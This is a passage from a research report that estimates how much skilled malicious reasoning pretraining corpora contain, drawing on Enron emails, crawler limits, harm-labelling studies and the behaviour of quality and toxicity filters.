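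Data already on the open web is harder to control. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall it, and that outsiders can use it to retrain a model whose developer left it out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that removing selected training data from protein models was effective and selective, but might not withstand such retraining. Access controls can also slow research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks how the access levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic, when scientists were sharing data quickly. The exemption for outbreaks partly addresses this concern, if someone grants it in time.

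Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers it unresolved whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a wider range. Lawmakers have taken an interest, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes about fifteen pages on legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. The data levels, at least, would restrict very little of the text that language models learn from, because they cover sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements, but not written reasoning about how to misuse a virus.

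### Offenders' own stories

"Son of Sam" laws, named after a New York serial killer, bear more directly on offenders' reasoning, since a memoir is one of the few places where a skilled offender might explain it. These laws don't ban any writing, but New York's version required anyone who contracted with an accused or convicted person for a work describing the crime to pay that person's earnings to a Crime Victims Board. The board held the money for victims who won a civil judgment within five years, and for other creditors. The law also applied to people who had merely admitted a crime in print, and to books that mentioned the crime only in passing.

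The test case concerned *Wiseguy*, a 1986 book about the organised crime figure Henry Hill. According to the encyclopedia entry *Simon & Schuster v. Crime Victims Board*, the publisher had paid Hill $98,250 and owed him another $27,958 when the board intervened. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Simon & Schuster v. Crime Victims Board* (1991). It accepted that the state had a compelling interest in compensating victims from the fruits of crime, but saw little reason to take the money only from what criminals earned through speech. It also found the law far too broad, noting that it would have applied to Augustine's *Confessions*, in which he admits stealing pears.

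The vote was 8 to 0, according to the Department of Justice's *The First Amendment Problems of "Son Of Sam" Laws*. The Congressional Research Service's *The "Son of Sam" Case* reports that the federal government and most states had laws with similar aims, and MTSU's *Son of Sam Laws Cases* records that Nevada's was struck down in 2004. Such laws can still discourage an offender who would write only for money, but they have never stopped anyone from telling the story for free.

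Copyright probably keeps more offenders' memoirs off the open web than these laws ever did, because publishers sell books instead of posting them online. It also keeps textbooks off the open web, and there are far more textbooks than offenders' memoirs. A developer who obtains books separately from web data recovers some of both.

### What a crawler can't collect

A public crawler such as Common Crawl's follows links and copies whatever a page shows to an anonymous visitor. It doesn't create accounts, so it misses forums that show threads only to members. It also misses email, private messages and hidden services, which are sites that people can reach only through anonymity software such as Tor. For years Common Crawl also cut files off at one megabyte, which damaged many long PDF reports.

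Login walls probably block a larger share of skilled malicious text than of clumsy malicious text. The price comparison in *Cream Skimming the Underground* suggested that skilled sellers prefer markets that vet their members. If so, a crawler collects more from beginners' forums than from the markets where better work is sold. The EU's regulation has a similar gap, because it exempts private messages and groups that select their members. It reaches slightly further than a crawler, since it covers forums that automatically admit anyone who registers.

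The effect of login walls partly overlaps with that of offenders' own motives for silence. If a gang plans in a private chat because it fears the police, the fear and the login wall keep the same written reasoning off the open web. An estimate that counts them as separate causes will overstate how much malicious reasoning is missing.

Much of the reasoning of benign experts is also missing from the open web. Engineers argue about designs in company chat, doctors discuss difficult cases in hospital systems, and many journals charge for access. Enron's emails became a standard research collection largely because a US energy regulator released them during an investigation, and few other companies' internal emails have been made public. But lawful experts often produce a public version of their work as well, such as a free preprint, open-source code or a conference talk, while a fraud gang has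 no reason to do so.

Sites that refuse crawlers have the opposite effect. A site can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, which Common Crawl obeys. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) studied the sites behind C4, a widely used training corpus. It found that restrictions added in a single year closed off about 5% of C4's text, but at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Those sources include news organisations and other professional publishers, so the refusals mainly keep out competent lawful writing.

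Developers can buy access to some of that text, and several have signed deals with news publishers and the discussion site Reddit. Security companies also sell access to collections of criminal chat, but developers have much less reason to put those in a training corpus.

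## Which lawful writing teaches the same reasoning?

Lawful writers publish a great deal of skilled adversarial reasoning. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) lists fields that depend on working out what an opponent intends and countering it, including military planning, intelligence, policing, information security and strategy games. People in all of these fields publish. If a model can learn from their writing how to find a weakness and mislead an opponent, it may hardly matter that fraudsters don't write about their methods.

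The existence of lawful writing that teaches the same reasoning is probably the best argument against worrying about the hypothesis, but it doesn't make the hypothesis false. In the selection model, a security researcher's account of a break-in counts as skilled benign text, so adding more such accounts to a corpus widens the skill gap between benign and malicious text. The objection is that the gap would then matter less, because the training data would already contain the reasoning and lack only the motive.

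How much of this reasoning a model has read in lawful writing depends on the kind of writing. A competent malicious plan usually combines a harmful aim, planning, deception, a technical method and the standpoint of the person carrying it out. Lawful texts tend to contain only some of these, and a model may or may not be able to combine parts from separate sources.

### Security writing

Computer security is the best-documented source. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer et al., 2026) used a classifier to find cybersecurity pages in FineWeb, a cleaned web corpus of about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The classifier selected about 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the corpus. That is a lot of text, but it presumably includes many antivirus adverts and pages of advice on choosing a password.

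The team also collected a more reliable set of 28,637 documents from chosen sources. Of these, 4,032 teach offensive skills through hacking tutorials and accounts of penetration tests, in which someone attacks a system with the owner's permission. These 4,032 documents make up a quarter of the set's tokens and average about 9,500 tokens each, four times as many as the documents on general security knowledge.

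Accounts of penetration tests can come very close to competent malicious reasoning. The writer is the attacker, and the better accounts include wrong guesses and dead ends. But many describe practice machines built to be broken into, so the writer knows from the start that there is a way in and no risk of arrest. A real intruder has neither assurance and must decide whether to try at all and when to stop.

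Vulnerability records and threat reports contain less of the attacker's thinking. *MiST* (2026), which describes how another security model was trained, draws on both, along with catalogues of attack patterns and rules for detecting intruders. These documents link a weakness to an attack, and an attack to the traces it leaves. Defenders write most of them, and they see the traces but have to guess why the attacker chose one target over another.

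The supply of such text is also growing, because both teams generated synthetic training data from the documents they collected. Suryanto and colleagues turned their 28,637 documents into 266,180 conversations.

### What a fraud judgment leaves out

A fraud judgment or the report of a public inquiry may explain at length a clever scheme that has already failed. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), an open training corpus, gives US court opinions a weight of 6.12%, four times that of English Wikipedia, though most cases involve no clever scheme.

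Suppose the treasurer of a model railway club diverts its money for three years and is then convicted. The judgment sets out how much money went missing, which accounting entries were false, who relied on them, and how an auditor noticed. A careful reader could learn from it how the scheme worked and why it failed.

The judgment doesn't record that the treasurer nearly gave up in the first month, rejected two other schemes as too risky, and spent weeks wondering whether the chairman suspected anything. The court had no evidence of this and didn't need any. It also leaves out the money the treasurer took from a bowls club ten years earlier, because nobody found out about it.

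Legal decisions also describe the plan in hindsight. The judge knows about the auditor, so the false entries look like an obvious mistake, but the treasurer had to choose them without knowing who would check. *Enron and the California Energy Crisis* (2022), a history of market manipulation by the US energy company Enron, notes that legal decisions are also organised around legal issues instead of the order of events, and that they rely on exhibits and testimony that a reader has to find elsewhere.

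### Strategy, bluff and confidence tricks

Writing on strategy and games often includes the options a person rejected and the doubts they had. Machiavelli's *The Prince* considers when a ruler should break a promise and compares the likely results. A military history may explain a feint from the point of view of the general who planned it, including the attacks he decided against. Books on negotiation discuss what to conceal from the other side and when.

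A poker player's account of a single hand can be closer still. It may cover what the opponent probably holds, what the opponent thinks the player holds, which bet would look suspicious, and how unsure the player was. A swindler reasons in much the same way. But the poker opponent has agreed to play, and the rules limit what either side can do, so the planning is much simpler than in most crimes.

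Books on confidence tricks and cheating are closest in subject, and a few take the cheat's side. *The Expert at the Card Table* (1902), for example, explains how to cheat at cards. The amount of such writing in a corpus is hard to estimate. Gao and colleagues, for instance, don't divide their books by subject.

The table gives a rough judgement of what a typical example of each kind supplies.

| Kind of writing | Harmful aim | Planning | Deception | Technical method | First-person standpoint |
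|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability records | No | No | Little | Yes | No |
| Penetration-test accounts | No | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Incident and threat reports | Described from outside | Reconstructed | Described | Yes | No |
| Judgments and fraud inquiries | Described from outside | Reconstructed | Described | Often | Only in quotations |
| Military and political strategy | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Little, often dated | Sometimes |
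| Books on confidence tricks | Usually described from outside | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Negotiation and games of bluff | No | Yes | Yes | Little | Often |
| Emails from inside a fraud | Occasionally | In fragments | Some | Some | Yes |
| Crime and spy fiction | Yes | Yes, but untested | Yes | Unreliable | Often |

Only the last two rows present a harmful aim from the viewpoint of someone who has it, apart from the occasional cheat's manual or ruthless book on statecraft.

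### The Enron emails

The Pile includes 0.88 GiB of emails from Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. Gao and colleagues added them so that models would learn what email looks like. The emails are unusually relevant here because people inside the company wrote them during the fraud, but most of them are not about it.

The best estimate of how much the messages discuss the fraud comes from a legal search exercise. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes how teams searched 569,034 messages for those relevant to an invented securities-fraud lawsuit against the company. Reviewers judged samples, a senior lawyer for each topic settled any disagreements that the teams raised, and the organisers used the results to estimate totals for the whole collection.

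| What the message relates to | Estimated messages | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" deals, which Enron used to disguise borrowing | 1,524 | 0.3% |
| Deals that Enron described as meeting the accounting rule FAS 140 | 3,801 | 0.7% |
| Whether Enron would meet its financial forecasts | 1,685 | 0.3% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 3,163 | 0.6% |
| Energy schedules and bids | 26,839 | 4.7% |
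| Football, including betting and fantasy leagues | 8,454 | 1.5% |

Even if no message belongs to two categories, the first four cover only 1.8% of the messages, not much more than the share about football. The categories are also broad. For example, the fourth would include a routine reminder about which files to keep. The energy category may include some of Enron's market manipulation, but scheduling and bidding were also the traders' ordinary work. Reasoning towards the accounting fraud therefore probably appears in well under 1.8% of the messages, although the requests could have missed some of it. The Pile uses an earlier version of the collection without attachments, so these shares apply to it only roughly.

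The people who knew most about the fraud are also poorly represented. *The Enron Email Corpus*, a guide to analysing the messages, reports that the collection leaves out the mailbox of finance chief Andrew Fastow and contains little from Jeffrey Skilling, another senior executive. An assistant handled much of chief executive Kenneth Lay's email. Noever (2020), in *The Enron Corpus*, notes that investigators took no legal action against 99.83% of the people with Enron email addresses. Vincent Kaminski, a research executive and one of the more prolific writers, had repeatedly warned about the company's practices, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013).

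Enron's emails allow an unusually direct test of whether wrongdoers write less than comparable colleagues. Brandy Aven's *The Paradox of Corrupt Networks* compares corrupt and honest projects at the company. People on the corrupt projects sent fewer emails and had fewer two-way exchanges, though the difference shrank the longer they stayed on a project. An earlier Science News report on the work describes the pattern of communication on corrupt projects as a hub with isolated spokes.

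All of these people worked for the same company, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between criminals and lawful experts in general. It supports the idea that wrongdoing reduces what people put in writing. But it measures how much they emailed each other, not their skill, so it can't show that the most competent wrongdoers wrote the least.

Enron's electricity traders in Portland were much less discreet. *Enron and the California Energy Crisis* traces how they learned to exploit California's new power markets, drawing on their emails, company documents and 380 transcribed phone calls. They studied the rules for weaknesses, tested ideas on a small scale, and turned the successful ones into routines with code names. One trial in 1999 cost Californians an estimated $4.6 million to $7 million, and Enron settled for $25,000. The trader who ran it wrote in an email assessing his own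 performance that the team needed to do more "California gaming".

This comes close to competent malicious reasoning, although the traders wouldn't have called it malicious. They thought they were taking advantage of a badly designed market, and at first they discussed it openly. Once regulators and lawyers took an interest, the traders began using mobile phones and chat rooms to avoid the company's monitored channels. Skilled wrongdoers may therefore write freely when they don't think of themselves as wrongdoers. Their writing can look like ordinary business correspondence, so it is easy to miss in a count of malicious text. The phone calls aren't in the Pile's email collection, so a model trained on it is exposed to only part of the scheme.

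More internal business text is coming onto the market. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* describes startups that sell their staff's messages for AI training when they close. One company that helps startups shut down handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. Most startups fail without committing fraud, so these sales probably add far more examples of ordinary office reasoning than of malicious reasoning.

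### Villains in fiction

Crime and spy novels can show a harmful plan from the schemer's point of view, including the motive, the doubts and the attempts to guess what other people suspect. The three book collections in the Pile and its film and television subtitles make up 16.5% of the training mix. That is an upper limit for fiction, since the largest collection also contains non-fiction, and only some of the fiction involves a schemer. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that books had the longest, most readable and most toxic documents of any source in the Pile, so unpleasant text isn't necessarily badly written. However, its toxicity measure detects insults, threats and obscenity, so a swindler's polite speech could score very low.

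A fictional plan doesn't have to work, because the author decides when the guard falls asleep and whether the victim believes the lie. The author can make a villain look brilliant by having everyone else behave as predicted. *Narrative Planning* (2014) gives an example of software that builds stories this way. The program first has a villain coerce a hero, then looks for a reason the villain would do it. A real offender has to start with the aim and find an action that will achieve it.

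Suspense creates another distortion, because writers often hide a plan that will succeed and explain in detail one that will fail. The plans that a model reads in full may therefore be the ones that fail.

Fiction is probably more useful for learning deception than for learning technical methods, because readers are more likely to notice an unconvincing lie than an inaccurate description of a lock. Some authors also know the work first-hand. John le Carré, for example, served in British intelligence before becoming a full-time novelist. Even so, a fictional deception only has to seem believable to readers, which is easier than deceiving a particular person.

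The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) includes a playful example of how a model can pick up a villain's style without much of the skill. Asked to play a supervillain planning to take over the United States, Hermes 4 began its reasoning with a codename, a lair and a signature weapon. Its plan had three phases, one of which relied on mind control. The prompt started the role-play with maniacal laughter, so this was a reasonable response and is weak evidence of what the model could do with a serious request.

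*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested villain role-play more systematically. Models played characters driven by arrogance or ambition better than manipulative ones, and were worst at portraying traits such as deceit and selfishness. The paper attributes this to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. A shortage of convincing schemers in the books they learned from could produce the same pattern. Testing base models, which haven't had safety training, would help tell the two explanations apart.

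## How much harmful text do web corpora contain, and how skilled is it?

Mendu and colleagues made the most detailed count of harmful text in web corpora. Like the other counts, it doesn't measure skill, but it gives a rough idea of how much text there is to search for competent malicious reasoning. Some of that reasoning will be outside the text counted as harmful, for example in the emails of Enron's electricity traders.

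### Three million labelled pages

Mendu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are filtered versions of Common Crawl. The model rated each page safe, topical or toxic for each of five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm (such as suicide or extreme dieting). A history of riots is topical, for example, while a page that endorses terrorism is toxic.

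To check the labels, the team took a million random Common Crawl pages and used a deliberately broad prompt to pick out about 50,000 that might involve one of the harms. They built a test set of 491 pages by choosing pages on every harm from these and adding some unrelated ones. Two specialists labelled each page independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Judged against the specialists' labels, GPT-4 Omni found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it called toxic were toxic. For illegal activities alone, both figures were 77%.

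| Corpus | Toxic, all harms | Topical, all harms | Toxic, illegal activities | Topical, illegal activities | Topical pages per toxic page, illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.75 |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.7 |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.7 |

The totals for toxic pages are not very informative about skilled malice. Most of Common Crawl's toxic pages are sexual, and the largest toxic category in FineWeb is self-inflicted harm, at 1.6% of pages. Skilled plotting is more likely to appear in the illegal activities category, whose toxic pages include detailed guides to financial fraud and methods for exposing people's private details. Across the three corpora, 47% of toxic pages in this category concern smuggling and 33% hacking. But the category is broader than malice. The paper's example is a guide to buying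 drugs online, which doesn't clearly wrong anyone else.

Pages that promote or assist illegal activities ("toxic" pages) make up about 0.8% of each of the three corpora, while the share of pages that discuss such activities ("topical" pages) is four times as high in FineWeb as in Common Crawl. FineWeb contains nearly three topical pages for every toxic one. The topical pages include tutorials on ethical hacking, so some also teach adversarial reasoning.

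The three rows come from separate samples, and the corpora draw on different crawls, so comparing them can't show which pages a filter removed. FineWeb and C4 also contain proportionally more news, health and legal pages than Common Crawl, and fewer shopping pages, which would raise the topical share even if no filter targeted crime-related pages.

### A small share of a very large corpus

If 0.9% of FineWeb's 15 trillion or so tokens are in toxic text about illegal activities, and a third of those concern hacking, the amount is

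15 trillion × 0.009 × 1/3 = 45 billion tokens

This assumes that toxic pages are as long as other pages, and that the one-third figure, which comes from all three corpora together, holds for FineWeb.

The estimate is probably too high. The RedSage team's classifier found only 89.8 billion tokens of cybersecurity text of any kind in FineWeb. If both numbers were right and referred to the same pages, half of the cybersecurity text would be toxic. A cybersecurity classifier may exclude some toxic hacking pages, such as offers of pirated software, but that is a guess.

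A tenth of the estimate would still be 4.5 billion tokens, about as much text as 30,000 long novels. If only 1 part in 91 of that were skilled, as in the invented example for the selection model, the corpus would hold about 50 million tokens of skilled malicious text on hacking alone. That would be several hundred novels' worth, though only about 1 token in 300,000 of the corpus.

What a model can do may depend more on the amount of a given kind of text in its training data than on that text's share of the data. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), which describes a searchable index of the training data for the Swiss model Apertus, reports how many times harmful terms occur but not their share of the text. It cites earlier research suggesting that what a model learns and memorises depends on the number of occurrences. It is less clear whether this is also true of ways of reasoning. If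 it is, a corpus with a large skill gap could still contain enough skilled malicious text for a model to learn from.

### How far to trust the labels

The test set contained only 21 toxic pages on illegal activities. GPT-4 Omni found about 16 of them, but with so few pages, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 90%.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because most web pages are harmless and any of them could be wrongly flagged. The reported precision implies that GPT-4 Omni wrongly flagged about 5 of the other 470 test pages, or 1.1%. If it made mistakes at that rate on ordinary web pages, false alarms alone would exceed the 0.8% of Common Crawl that it flagged, so the count would not be evidence that toxic pages exist.

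That is much too pessimistic, because the test set is full of pages about crime, hate and suicide, which are easy to misclassify. If false alarms instead occurred only among the 5% of pages that the broad prompt picked out, they would add about 0.05 percentage points, and the estimate would hardly change. The true figure depends on the false-alarm rate for ordinary pages, which Mendu and colleagues don't report.

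*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found a similar effect within long inputs. When harmful sentences made up a smaller part of the input, three language models missed more of them, and a larger share of what they flagged was harmless. The models were also worse at recognising implicit harm than explicit harm, at least when they read sentences one at a time.

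The result also depends on which model does the labelling. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found only 55% of the toxic test pages and its Gemma 2 27B found 23%. Mendu and colleagues expected this, since they had refined the instructions for GPT-4 Omni. But it means another team couldn't reproduce the percentages from the written definitions alone.

People also disagree, particularly about what to do with a text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), two linguistics students judged whether each of 500 sentences should be removed from a training set. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.46. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which automatic filters had disagreed, so it was harder than average.

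### Other counts

Older estimates show how much depends on the definition of harm. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) examined 81 gigabytes of Common Crawl and found hate speech on 2% to 6% of pages and sexually explicit material on about 2%, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025). Mendu and colleagues found a similar share of sexual material in Common Crawl, 2.2%, but only 0.2% for toxic hate and violence, or 1.4% with topical pages included. Pornography is easy to recognise under most definitions, but a count of hate speech changes greatly if it includes people reporting or discussing hatred.

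Word searches have the same difficulty. Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus, and searched it for insults and slurs. The top results for a crude German phrase meaning "shut up" included a humour site and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. In a separate English corpus, a search for the claim that vaccines cause autism returned a parenting site that denies it. Researchers can't use an index like this to estimate how much malicious text there is or how skilled it is, but they could use it to check whether a corpus contains a particular document, such as the leaked chats of a ransomware gang.

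Another approach is to score severity. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to score FineWeb pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then trained classifiers to predict the scores. Most pages scored 0. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) applied one of these classifiers to 500 billion tokens of Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Documents scoring 3 or more made up 5.5% of the tokens.

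That 5.5% probably overstates the amount of harmful text by a lot. A page can score 3 just for briefly mentioning a crime, and Maini and colleagues designed their classifiers to catch as much unsafe text as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. One small model they tried as a scorer gave a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity".

A high score doesn't indicate skill either. The scoring instructions give a 4 to a single sentence that calls the government corrupt and says people should overthrow it. A competent plan for a coup might also score 4 or 5. The team trained one type of classifier on FineWeb pages supplemented with toxic examples from the message board 4chan, a hate speech dataset and a collection of abusive comments. Such a classifier may well be better at detecting abuse than at detecting politely worded fraud.

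In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) come closest to describing the quality of harmful text, because one of them read some of it. They took 200,000 random documents from Dolma, an earlier corpus in the same series, and asked four language models to find extremist ones, using three definitions of extremism. When the models could apply any of the definitions, each flagged between 390 and 1,262 documents. GPT-4o mini then rechecked the flagged documents and confirmed between 217 and 280 for each model, or 0.11% to 0.14% of the sample. The models' results look much closer after this step partly because the same model did all the checking. Nikolaev and Mattheis treat their count as a lower bound, since they had no good way to find documents the models missed.

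Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 of the confirmed texts closely. Ten were extremist, and two of those called openly for violence. Six expressed hatred without the usual extremist narratives, and four were news reports. The paper describes the texts as long and not entirely coherent, which fits the idea that most malicious writing is clumsy. But Mattheis's codes record ideology and hatred, not planning, and the paper doesn't compare the texts with benign political writing, much of which isn't coherent either.

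None of the 30 texts contained a jihadist narrative. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that this may be because platforms comply with strict rules against designated terrorist groups, most of which are jihadist. If so, moderation would be changing which movements a corpus represents. But the sample is small, and the absence could also be due to which websites Dolma draws on.

One text in the sample aimed to make extreme ideas seem normal. Writers often design such material to stay within platform rules, which makes it hard to classify. A careful fraudster has a similar reason to avoid incriminating words. Language models are also worse at recognising implicit harm, so harm counts probably miss a larger share of skilled malicious text than of crude abuse. Measuring skill only in pages a classifier flagged would then overestimate the skill gap.

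Most of these counts cover only English. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, looked for signs of pornography, gambling and other spam in 11 Chinese corpora. They measured what share of the frequent strings of three or more Chinese characters came from such content. The share ranged from 0.5% to 83% across the corpora. In Chinese pages from Common Crawl, it was 35% in 2024 and 80% in 2026. These figures leave out most ordinary Chinese words, which are shorter, so they aren't comparable with shares of pages. But they show that the amount of unwanted text can differ greatly between corpora in the same language and can change within two years. Most of this text is presumably advertising, which contains very little reasoning of any kind.

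### Measuring skill directly

A direct test of the skill gap, reading (b), would compare the skilled share of malicious pages with the skilled share of benign pages. Much of the data already exists. The percentages Mendu and colleagues report imply that about 24,000 of their 3 million pages are toxic pages on illegal activities. Researchers would need to remove false alarms and pages that harm nobody else, but keep the crude and pointless malicious pages, which belong in the total. They should also read a random sample of the pages GPT-4 Omni labeled safe or topical, to reduce the bias against well-disguised text.

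Each remaining page needs one score for the quality of its reasoning and another for how much of the reasoning it shows. Raters should not know the writer's aim, because disapproval might lower their scores. An editor could remove some clues, but a plan for card fraud is hard to disguise, so measuring the bias is more practical. Researchers could write many pairs of texts like the memo and the diary from the village vegetable show, mix them with the real pages and see whether the malicious versions get lower scores. This is especially important if the raters are language models, since developers train them to refuse harmful requests.

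The study should also compare similar pages. Comparing forum posts about stolen cards with banking textbooks would mostly show that textbooks are more thorough than forum posts. Matching pages by subject and format, such as posts about card fraud with posts about payment systems, avoids this. But matching can also hide part of the gap. If honest experts write textbooks and skilled fraudsters don't, that is one reason skilled malicious text is missing. The study should therefore report the skill gap both with and without matching.

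Small errors by the raters could distort the result. Suppose that 1% of malicious pages and 36% of benign pages are skilled, and that raters recognise 90% of skilled pages but mislabel 3% of unskilled pages as skilled. They would report shares of 3.9% and 34%, so a 36-fold difference would look like a 9-fold one. Having someone who knows the subject reread at least the pages marked as skilled would remove many of these errors.

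*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) contains 23.6 billion web pages, or 24 trillion tokens, labelled for depth of reasoning, from none to exceptional, and for technical correctness. It also labels each page's subject, using a system like a library's, and its type, such as a tutorial or a question-and-answer forum. These are most of the labels a matched comparison needs, but none records harm or the writer's aim.

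Essential-Web doesn't answer the question as it stands, though researchers could add the missing label to a random sample. They would still have to read the pages, because a long manifesto might score well for depth even if its writer never worked out how to do anything. The labels also came from a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, and either model might give lower scores to pages with an unpleasant purpose. Hojel and colleagues had six people label 1,150 documents for subject, type, depth of reasoning and educational level, and each person's labels agreed more with those of two large language models than with those of the other people. This suggests that the models are consistent, but also that people don't share a clear idea of some of these categories.

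Essential-Web also excludes most pages with more than ten words from a list of obscene terms, unless they appear to contain mathematics or code. This filter probably removes more rants than careful plans, so the remaining malicious pages may be more skilled on average than those on the raw web. Researchers would need unfiltered pages to study what people publish, but should use the filtered corpus to study what a model is trained on.

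The study wouldn't have to be very large. It would need about 430 pages in each group to distinguish a skilled share of 5% from one of 10%, by the usual statistical standards and before any matching. If 0.9% of pages carry the toxic label for illegal activities, and about three quarters of those labels are correct, researchers would have to label roughly 60,000 random pages to find 430 pages with a correct toxic label, which is about a fiftieth of the number Mendu and colleagues labelled.

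## What do quality and toxicity filters do to skilled harmful text?

A quality filter keeps text that resembles a chosen set of good text, and a toxicity filter removes text that looks offensive or harmful. Both respond to style, subject and tone, not to how well the writer reasoned. These features differ between skilled and clumsy writers and between malicious and benign ones, so either filter could change the skill gap between malicious and benign text.

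### How a quality filter works

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune et al., 2025) describes the usual method of quality filtering. The developer picks a small reference set of good text, such as Wikipedia articles, books or answers to questions. A program converts each document into a list of numbers that summarises its content. The developer then trains a simple classifier to distinguish reference documents from ordinary web pages, using equal numbers of each. The classifier gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for pages that look more like reference text. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, say the top 10%, and discards the rest.

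If the classifier were perfect, the score would depend on a single ratio. A document that is r times as likely to turn up in the reference set as in the crawl would score

r / (1 + r)

A document four times as likely to appear in the reference set as on the web scores 0.8, and one equally likely in both scores 0.5. A careful plan for a fraud would be very rare in an encyclopedia, but it is also rare on the web, so in principle it could score as well as an ordinary article. Real classifiers are trained on few or no such plans, so their scores probably depend on vocabulary and style.

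Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that a quality filter helps largely by removing bad text. Developers often assume that it collects text like the reference set. The researchers tested this assumption by training 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller selections from a web corpus. Accuracy on a science test generally rose as the selection got stricter, but with most reference sets, the models eventually got worse at predicting the reference text itself. That shouldn't happen if the filter were simply finding more text like it. If the researchers are right, well-written harmful text has a good chance of surviving, because text that doesn't look like spam can pass the filter without looking much like Wikipedia.

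### Word lists, toxicity scores and educational value

The crudest filter is a word list. The original version of C4 left out every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. Such a filter removes a rant with one swear word but keeps a politely worded extortion letter.

Toxicity classifiers use more than single words. A popular one, Perspective API, was trained on online comments labelled by people. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) adopts its definition of toxicity, roughly language so rude or unreasonable that it might drive someone out of a discussion. A politely worded plan to defraud a pensioner is not toxic by this definition.

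Polite wording protects harmful text less when the toxicity filter is very strict. Welbl and colleagues removed C4 documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus respectively. Only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more, so the strictest filter must have removed a lot of harmless text, and it could have removed politely worded harmful plans too. What gets removed also depends on the classifier. *What Are They Filtering Out?* compared two classifiers and found that one flagged only 36% of the sentences that the other flagged.

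Newer quality filters use standards other than resemblance to an encyclopedia. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compares two popular ones. To make FineWeb-Edu, developers asked a large language model to rate the educational value of web pages, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. The other filter, from the DCLM project, selects text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. A fraud tutorial written as a clear, friendly explanation might score better with the DCLM filter than with FineWeb-Edu's, although nobody seems to have tested this.

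The two filters select different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applied both to one Common Crawl snapshot and listed the 1,000 websites that contributed most to each selection. Only 368 sites were on both lists. *Nemotron-CC* therefore combined several classifiers to catch more good documents, which also gives an unusual document more than one chance of being selected.

Much of these filters' effect comes from changing the mix of subjects and formats. Wettig and colleagues copied the mix that FineWeb-Edu produces, without using its scores to choose individual pages, and reproduced up to 84% of its benefit on standard tests. A filter may therefore reject a well-reasoned page on card fraud because of its subject or format.

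### Does harmful text get through?

The 2023 guide to pretraining data by Longpre and colleagues is still a useful test of both kinds of filter, although its models are small and old by current standards. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in age, sources or filtering. Their quality classifier, which Google had used for PaLM, compared pages with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They measured toxicity with Perspective API.

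Highly toxic documents scored higher for text quality than less toxic ones, and they were much longer. Books account for some of this, because they score high for both toxicity and quality. Pages that scored high and low for quality contained about the same amount of profanity and toxicity, so removing the low-scoring pages did little to make the corpus less profane or toxic.

Models trained on the filtered text produced slightly more toxic language. The table shows results for C4, and its last column gives the average percentage change across three tests.

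| Version of C4 | Share of documents kept | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest quality filter | 91% | +7.3% |
| Stricter quality filter | 73% | +11.1% |
| Strictest quality filter | 46% | +9.6% |
| Inverse filter, which removes the best-scoring pages | 73% | +9.7% |
| Word list | 79% | −25.6% |
| Strictest toxicity filter | 61% | −52.1% |

The inverse filter removed as many pages as the stricter quality filter, but from the opposite end of the quality ranking, and toxic output rose by nearly as much. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a single quality score can't explain this. The rise in toxic output after quality filtering therefore doesn't establish that quality filters concentrate well-written toxic text and that models learn from it.

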